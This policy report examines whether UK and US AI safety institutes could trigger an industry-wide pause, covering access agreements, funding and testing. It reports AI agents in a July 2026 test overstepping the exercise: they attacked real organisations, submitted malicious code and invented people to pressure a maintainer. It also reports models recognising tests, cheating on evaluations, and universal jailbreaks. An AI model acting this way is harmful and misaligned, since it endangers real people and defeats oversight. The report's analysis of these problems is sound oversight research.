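# Government AI safety institutes as triggers for an industry-wide pause

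## What the institutes are and what calling a pause would require

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for serious risks, such as whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into computer networks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed. The institutes test private companies' models, mostly with the companies' consent, and share the results with officials, the companies and sometimes the public.

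The institutes see models from rival companies and sell none of their own, so they are obvious candidates for the harder job of declaring that the danger has grown too great and that the leading companies must all stop for a while. These companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A pause is a temporary stop to their work, and the trigger is the body or rule whose declaration starts it. A pause is industry-wide if it binds every frontier developer in a jurisdiction, not only the one whose model prompted it.

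Neither the British nor the American institute currently has the authority to call a pause of any kind. Either could announce that a model is dangerous, but the announcement would not legally require any company to stop.

### The institutes and their legal footing

The British institute came out of the AI safety summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and they can change its tasks in the same way. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is usually abbreviated to UK AISI.

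The Biden administration established the American institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, hosts it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

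The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term, "super intelligence", applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but the legal definition of the technology stays the same, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The next day NIST staff revised the agency's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as recently renamed, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change very probably followed from the order. Because it is the same body and nearly all of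 its record dates from its time as CAISI, this report uses CAISI for the centre under either name.

Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, which the House Science Committee lists:

- to be industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research
- to carry out unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities and of national security risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons)
- to lead evaluations of American and adversary systems
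- to coordinate evaluation work with other federal agencies
- to make voluntary agreements with companies
- to work with NIST on guidelines and to ensure US dominance of international AI standards

Nothing in the list involves telling a company what to do. The 2026 renaming doesn't seem to have changed the centre's role, since its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still opens by describing the centre as industry's point of contact for testing.

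CAISI also had no statute of its own as late as June 2026. The House Science Committee had passed a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the committee advanced another bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, which would put CAISI into law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but would not by itself enable it to trigger a pause, because a law can authorise an office and its funding without giving it any power over companies.

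Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada run broadly similar institutes. The European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and, unlike the others, has a binding law, the AI Act, to enforce.

### What a pause would stop

A government might want to halt any of three activities: training, internal use or release. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. During internal use, the developer's own staff use the model for coding and experiments, often well before the public has access. To release a model, the developer sells access over the internet or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

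Which of these to stop depends on the danger. If the worry is that the public will misuse a model, a pause in release is enough, and it is the cheapest kind, since customers keep the models they already have. But it does nothing about a model that might do damage while running inside the company, or that thieves might copy from the company's servers. A pause in internal use prevents that damage but only partly addresses theft, since the weights are still on the servers. Only a pause in training prevents the developer from building a stronger model. It leaves very expensive chips idle, although the developer can save a half-trained model and resume later.

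Institutes do much of their work as pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing before a model's public release. By then most of the training is over, and the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks. An alarm at that point could still hold back the release, cut short internal use, or stop the next training run, but it would come too late to stop the run that produced the model.

A pause is harder to enforce once a model's weights are public. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and also made its weights public. An order to Z.ai could now affect its later models, but it could not recall the copies that other people hold.

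A phrase like "the government shut it down" can obscure these distinctions. The US order in June 2026 targeted two Anthropic models and took them offline, whereas an industry-wide pause would halt training at every frontier developer.

### Finding, order and enforcement

Calling a pause involves three roles, which different bodies can hold. The first is to make a finding, a formal conclusion that a model has crossed a stated danger threshold. The second is to issue an order, a legally binding instruction to stop. The third is to enforce the order by checking that the chips are idle or the model is switched off, and by penalising any company that cheats.

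*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. CAISI has only the testing role, which it shares with private firms.

A test result can be far from a finding, as a recent example shows. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Each question is deliberately ambiguous, with a harmless use and a possible harmful one, such as a synthesis process that could produce a good material or a bad one. FedScoop reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. Models still answered most of the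 questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

That last result is uncomfortable, but a score of 67% does not by itself justify a pause. Someone must have decided in advance what score on what test counts as too dangerous, and must have grounds for thinking that a model with that score gives real help to a person who could not otherwise make the weapon. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This seems right, but it does not specify who in the government should do each, and "the government" includes both a chemist at CAISI and the president.

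There is a case for having one body make the finding and another order the pause. Companies may be more open with testers who cannot shut them down, and an official who answers to voters is better placed than a laboratory scientist to weigh the economic cost of a pause. The drawback is that the second body can delay acting on the first body's finding.

### Why developers cannot simply agree to stop

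A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to those that carry on, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Developers may therefore need a trigger to stop, even when the danger is plain. As a toy example, suppose there are two developers. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them, where higher is better.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
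| Developer stops | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 2 | 1 |

This developer is frightened enough to prefer a joint stop to any other outcome, but it will stop only if it thinks the rival probably will too. If *p* is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is worth 3*p* and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better only when *p* is above one half. With more rivals, the required confidence in each one rises quickly. If there are five, their decisions are independent, and a single holdout spoils the pause, the developer needs to be about 87% sure that each will stop (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

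If the 2 becomes a 4, the developer's favorite outcome is to continue while its rival pauses. Continuing is then better for it whatever the rival does, so no amount of reassurance will persuade it to pause. Only a penalty will, and in these units the expected fine for continuing must be more than 1.

The real developers' payoffs are unknown and presumably differ from company to company. In the first version of the game, a public finding that everyone believes might be enough to trigger a pause, because each developer then knows what the others know. In the second, a pause would also require an order. A finding could also move a company from the second game to the first by convincing its managers that racing ahead is more dangerous than they had thought.

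A developer cannot easily supply that finding itself. Rivals have reason to doubt its alarm, because a pause could preserve its lead if it is ahead or give it time to catch up if it is behind. They also cannot check the alarm, because developers don't give competitors access to unreleased models.

Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, Britain and the EU, rivals generally may not agree to restrict output, and a pact to hold back new models looks much like such an agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because it endangered public safety. A court might be more lenient towards a short, narrow pause, but a cautious company lawyer would not want to risk it. A government order largely removes the problem, because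 companies that obey it are not making an agreement with one another. A public finding without an order helps less, though each company could still respond to it independently.

US policy currently leans towards letting AI companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump’s AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation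 for safety and security standards.

Such an organisation could write useful standards, but if it were the trigger for a pause, its members would be voting on whether to halt themselves and their competitors. A private testing firm has a milder conflict of interest if the developers are its customers. A government institute is attractive mainly because it has no product to sell and can examine several companies' models in confidence. But it answers to a government that may badly want its own country's companies to win.

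### The jobs a trigger must do

For an institute's declaration to stop the whole industry, seven things have to go right.

1. The institute must see the models, early enough to matter. At present it depends on voluntary access agreements, non-binding arrangements under which a developer lets it test.
2. It must test them well enough to notice a dangerous ability, including one that the developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss.
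3. It must reach a finding that survives attack from a company with billions of dollars at stake. It can go wrong in two ways: a false alarm, where it calls for a pause and the danger is absent, or a miss, where the danger is present and it stays silent.
4. Someone with legal power must turn the finding into an order, quickly.
5. The order must cover every frontier developer, and the institute must apply the same test to each, whatever its nationality, market position or relations with the government. That even-handedness is what neutrality means here. Developers in other countries are out of reach of a national order, so this job has an international part.
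6. The finding must withstand political pressure. A minister or president who blocks, delays, hides or replaces an institute's judgement is carrying out an override, and an institute that exists by ministerial decision has little protection against one.
7. Someone must say when the pause ends.

The last job, deciding when the pause ends, deserves more attention than it gets because it affects whether anyone will agree to start one. An open-ended pause gives companies a strong reason to fight it in court and a president a strong reason not to order it. A fixed end date solves that but encourages developers to wait it out and change nothing. The alternative is to end the pause when a model passes a stated test, such as showing that its safeguards now hold. That gives developers a reason to fix the problem, but it requires a test that people trust. If the pause is industry-wide, someone must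 also decide whether the first company to pass may restart alone or must wait until every company has passed.

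## Getting access to the models: what the voluntary agreements allow

An institute can download a model whose weights are public and test it without asking anyone. The strongest American models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers, and before release an institute sees only what the developer chooses to show it. Voluntary agreements have given institutes more access than a sceptic might have expected in 2023. But they mostly cover models close to release, and a body that might have to stop a training run would need to see much more.

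### The American agreements

In August 2024 the American institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST announced no minimum testing time and no rule on who could publish the results. At first the institutes did publish. In November 2024 they released a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They called their findings preliminary, partly because their time had been limited.

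On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements, even though CAISI has no statutory basis.

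NIST says developers "frequently", though not necessarily always, give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the filters. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST again gave no testing period or publication rule. It also did not mention reasoning traces, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, which sometimes show that the model has recognised a test.

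CAISI had to take down the May announcement shortly after posting it, while the White House was working out a new executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In June, CAISI was reported to have received instructions to stop publishing its findings altogether. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the centre publish where possible, and praised its public tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the reports are right, the White House can stop CAISI from publishing even when a developer consents.

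### The British memoranda

UK AISI's access to models initially depended on a promise leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute such access to their next models, and that Anthropic had not done so for the models it released that March. Only Google DeepMind had come close to providing it. None of the developers that failed to provide access seems to have faced consequences. Access then improved, and within seven months UK AISI was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

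The UK government has since signed memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are broad partnership documents that cover security among several other subjects. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "voluntary, not legally binding", and its passage on security mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI describes the whole agreement as "non-binding commitments to explore", which falls short of a commitment to hand over a model by a given date.

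Google DeepMind agreed to exchange technical information with UK AISI, including on signs that AI progress is accelerating, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. The memorandum is also voluntary and runs for 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications. The research covers how to monitor reasoning traces, which Google DeepMind (2025) also lists among the joint projects. This work is useful, but it doesn't oblige the company to supply the traces of each new model.

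UK AISI gets more access than these texts provide for. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and important cyber-safety filters switched off, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Developers' lawyers may want stricter conditions before the next such test.

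### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second American route to unreleased models, and the order does not mention CAISI. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process runs as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.
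2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.

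The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model three days ahead is within the terms. An earlier draft asked for at least 90 days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (20 May 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called the cut a minor win for the technology industry. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted its developer's control, would not count as "covered" unless it was also good at hacking.

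The order's section on frontier models ends by refusing to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalled that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve drugs before they are sold. The refusal only prevents this section from being read as creating a licence, and another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the government used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

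The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. White House staff went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and had since worked largely from memory. They still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or what exactly counted as covered. CBS News reported the next day that the White House had still not published the framework.

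Sources who leaked the framework's outline to Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes models with public weights. This is an odd gap if the aim is a pause, since a developer could avoid review by publishing a model's weights, which no later order can reverse.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the text, the participants' names and the legal basis. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for the group, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products. That goes beyond the text of the order, but the government's reply in October, which withheld all 30 records it had found, gave the complaint some support. *White House Withholds All 30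 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the official index by the small news site Bot Mutiny, lists 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving companies' early customers before they had finished writing it.

### What a pause would need

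A pause in training requires someone to look at a model during training. The executive order allows this, because a developer can ask about a model under development. But Axios reported that officials in August encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing is sensible for product testing, since results from a half-trained model soon go out of date, but it is too late to stop the training run. Britain's information exchange with Google DeepMind could give earlier warning if the company chose to share what it was seeing.

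Models that developers use only in-house are even harder for the institutes to access. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack involved an unreleased model, and OpenAI's researchers traced the trouble back to early May, as Nolan recounted. A review tied to the release date could easily have come too late. If a developer never plans to release a model, perhaps because it is more valuable as an in-house researcher, the review may never happen. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but nothing NIST has announced requires developers to tell CAISI that such models exist.

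One reported term of the framework comes close to a pause in internal use. Axios reported that while the government reviews a model, "employees would be limited from accessing models" and logs would record who did. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though it could also mean government reviewers. If Nolan is right, companies have voluntarily accepted up to a month of restricted internal use, near the end of development, for each covered model they submit.

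If a pause ends when a model passes a test, an institute has to be able to retest the model. It may also want to retest at other times, because developers keep changing a model's training, tools and safeguards after the first test. The American agreements provide for work after release, but NIST has not described any right to demand it. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI tested its old and new safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic had a strong reason to agree, because its models were offline and it wanted them back, but a company whose product was selling well might be slower to agree.

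None of these arrangements makes it illegal for a developer to decline, delay or leave, so the pressure to take part is informal. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wondered in its *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) whether officials would use the review to impose "soft mandates". They probably can, since the government is a large customer and has shown that it can take a model off the market. But informal pressure works best on companies that need official favour, and officials can apply it unevenly. It also leaves a developer with no obvious way to contest a decision. Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August what appeal or remediation process there would be, according to Campus Technology's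 *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Candour and compulsion

One advantage of voluntary access is that it can start without a statute. Its terms can also change as fast as the models do. Companies that volunteer may lend engineers, explain odd results and provide versions of their models without safeguards, whereas a company answering a legal demand might provide only what is required and respond through a lawyer.

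Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse to have a model tested. This may be tolerable for ordinary product testing, because most developers gain from a second opinion. It is a much bigger problem when test results are supposed to trigger a pause, since a developer has the most reason to withhold a model when it suspects the model would fail. An institute could thoroughly test the models of four cooperative companies and miss a dangerous one at a fifth that refused. Neither of NIST's two announcements of agreements lists Meta, for example.

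Making access compulsory would remove the veto, but some fear that developers would share less with a body that could halt them. Suppose a company could show the institute a worrying result or keep it to itself. Sharing brings a benefit *b*, such as expert help and goodwill, but raises the chance of a pause by *q*, and the pause would cost the company *L*. The company shares if *b* > *qL*. If a pause would cost $1 billion and *q* is 2%, the expected cost of sharing is $20 million, which may well exceed the benefit.

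A legal duty to share adds a possible fine to the company's calculation. If the fine for hiding the result is *F* and the chance of getting caught is *d*, the company shares when *b* + *dF* > *qL*. If we ignore *b* and keep the same $20 million at stake, a fine of about $22 million is enough when the chance of getting caught is 90%, but at 10% the fine must exceed $200 million. A legal duty should therefore work fairly well for things that are hard to hide, such as a finished model or a training run that fills a known data centre, but it will do little to make a company share an engineer's hunch that something is wrong.

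Events in 2026 offer some evidence that companies will keep giving a government access to their models even when it has the power to halt them. After the government took its models offline in June, Anthropic promised earlier access and staff to work beside the evaluators. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave them a cybersecurity model ahead of its release, as Forlini reported. However, these are visible kinds of sharing, which a nervous company would want officials to notice. The government had acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of one of the Anthropic models. Researchers elsewhere now have a reason to hesitate before writing such a report, and outsiders would have trouble telling if they did.

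American aviation handles a similar problem by dividing the work between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can inspect aircraft and airline records without the airline's consent. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports from them about their own mistakes since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that they report promptly. In a similar system for AI, one office would compel developers to provide access to models, training logs and records of internal use, while a separate office would take confidential reports from their staff. The institutes could run the second office largely as they are, but the first would need a law to give it the power to compel access.

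## Testing the models: staff, money and track record

Once a developer hands over a model, an institute needs skilled people, computers and good tests to learn anything from it. UK AISI is reasonably well supplied with all three and publishes much of what it finds. CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's funding, and outsiders can see little of its work.

### Money, staff and computing power

In June 2026, UK AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. That figure seems to be the value of national machines it shares with other researchers, not money it can spend.

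CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees if none of it went to computers.

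Both institutes pay less than the private sector. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. UK AISI advertised most technical jobs that year at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere. UK AISI has still recruited well, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

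The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, more than 50 times UK AISI's yearly budget. An institute doesn't need to match that, because testing a finished model costs far less than training one. IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and by IFP's formula less than $6 million of that would go on computing. The computing figure may be too low, because UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable a model appears. A tester on a tight budget could therefore underrate a model.

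CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, though he told the July hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. IFP thinks $26 million would pay for basic tests for the most serious risks and not much else.

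### How a test campaign runs

A testing campaign starts when the developer gives testers a working version of the model, often with reduced safeguards. Engineers connect it to software that lets it run commands and use tools, which turns it into an agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, and American testers use it too, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

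The testers run each task repeatedly, because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Then they study what it did. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's working to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a raw score can be badly misleading. The institute then reports to the developer and officials, and sometimes to the public.

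UK AISI covers **cyberattacks** better than any other area, partly because success is easy to check. In a basic exercise, the agent has to find a protected piece of data, and in a harder one it has to work its way through a cyber range, a simulated network that resembles a real organisation's. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests, this Anthropic model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step job that would take a person about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but no earlier model had succeeded even once.

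In biology, testers can't let a model help make a real pathogen, so they have software score its answers to hundreds of questions, or they set it longer scientific tasks. Finding out whether a high-scoring model would really help a novice in a laboratory takes slow trials with people. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they could, any attempt to restrict access to those tools would be weaker. According to NIST, CAISI can draw on specialists from other agencies for its work on biological weapons through TRAINS, a task force it convenes.

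**Loss of control** is the risk that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. Testers put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind on whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. UK AISI has also built tests of whether agents can copy themselves or break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment they run in. But a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

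UK AISI's research topics include AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2024 it paid for interviews with AI researchers on the subject. But as of late October 2026, its blog listed no evaluation devoted to the question. An institute could test a model on research problems and compare its results with those of human researchers. That wouldn't show how much faster a company's research is moving, which also depends on how its staff use the model and how much computing power they have for experiments. To measure that, a tester would need the company's internal records.

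CAISI's six official tasks don't mention loss of control or the automation of AI research, and its public work hardly touches either. These are serious gaps if CAISI is to trigger a pause in training, because risks now emerge earlier, during development, as UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

### Published results

UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request, for every system they tried. Finding one for biological misuse took them 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, so safeguards can improve quickly when a developer works on them. In February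 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems.

In another exercise, attackers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The success rate was about 3%, which might deter only casual users.

In a July 2026 comparison, UK AISI found that recent models with public weights performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a pause covered only closed models and the gap held, within about half a year anyone could download a model that hacks as well as the closed ones.

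CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is high for its budget. But NIST's announcement didn't list the models or the results, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical evaluation was a month of probing or an afternoon of standard questions. UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, but CAISI has stopped publishing its own research. It also lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

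### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence of how UK AISI performs under strain comes from a test that went wrong. In late July 2026, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The models had open internet access and their hacking filters were disabled. This was standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time, because it wanted to see what a capable attacker could do with the models.

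In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

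The task was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs the instructions were sound and the agent still broke out of the exercise.

UK AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

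Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An institute calling for a pause would need to have settled whether it agrees, because the developer would very likely reply that its model had identified the scenario as only a test.

The episode reflects badly on UK AISI's competence in one respect: nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring picked it up only on the morning of 28 July. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable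 practice". UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

The institute handled disclosure much better. Within a week it had published a 35-page technical report, which even a critical article, Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, called "admirably thorough". It said it would have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. It also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Staying silent would have been risky, since some of the activity had taken place in public, but reporting its own mistakes this quickly will probably make the institute more credible when it reports a developer's.

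Because of the incident, UK AISI also suspended its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Some work continued, and on 28 September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But if an alarm had come in August, the institute would have had to respond without some of its most demanding tests.

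### Testing several developers at once

A decision on an industry-wide pause might require results on the best models of five or six developers within days. UK AISI could probably manage this for hacking. The July exercise tested seven models on two cyber ranges, and the tests and software already existed.

Rare behaviour is harder to catch at that speed. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, 43 runs have only a 35% chance of revealing it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 runs (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Doing this for five developers would take 1,500 runs, 12 times as many as in July. Computers can do the runs in parallel, but people still have to repair broken tasks and check the worrying transcripts.

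A few days may be too short to test for loss-of-control risks, however many staff an institute has. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Trials of whether a model helps novices with biology also take longer than a few days.

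UK AISI would also need to receive the models on time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days.

CAISI could perhaps test one model thoroughly in a few days, or several if it used ready-made tests and borrowed staff from other agencies. Its 2026 funding is well below the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful centre. More money would help, and so would routinely testing every developer's models on the same tasks throughout the year. Testers would then already have a baseline for each company when an alarm came, and could run only the tests relevant to the new danger. UK AISI is fairly close to this for hacking, but neither institute has adequate tests for loss of control or AI-driven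 research.

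## When a test result would justify stopping everyone

Suppose UK AISI or CAISI tests a new model and gets an alarming score. For that score to justify an industry-wide pause, the institute needs a danger threshold fixed in advance and a test that tracks the danger. It also has to estimate what the model could do for someone who tried harder than the testers did, and judge whether the developer's safeguards would hold. It needs grounds for thinking that rival models are close behind, too. A failure at any of these points can undermine the case for a pause, and there were failures at several of them in 2026.

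### From a score to a finding

If an institute sets its threshold after seeing a model's test result, the developer can say the institute placed it just below that result. But a threshold fixed in advance can still be ambiguous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold Anthropic's policy sets for counting the company's own progress as dramatically accelerated. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities advancing twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. This definition is fairly precise, but it leaves room for argument about how to measure capabilities, which earlier period to compare with, and whose expectations count.

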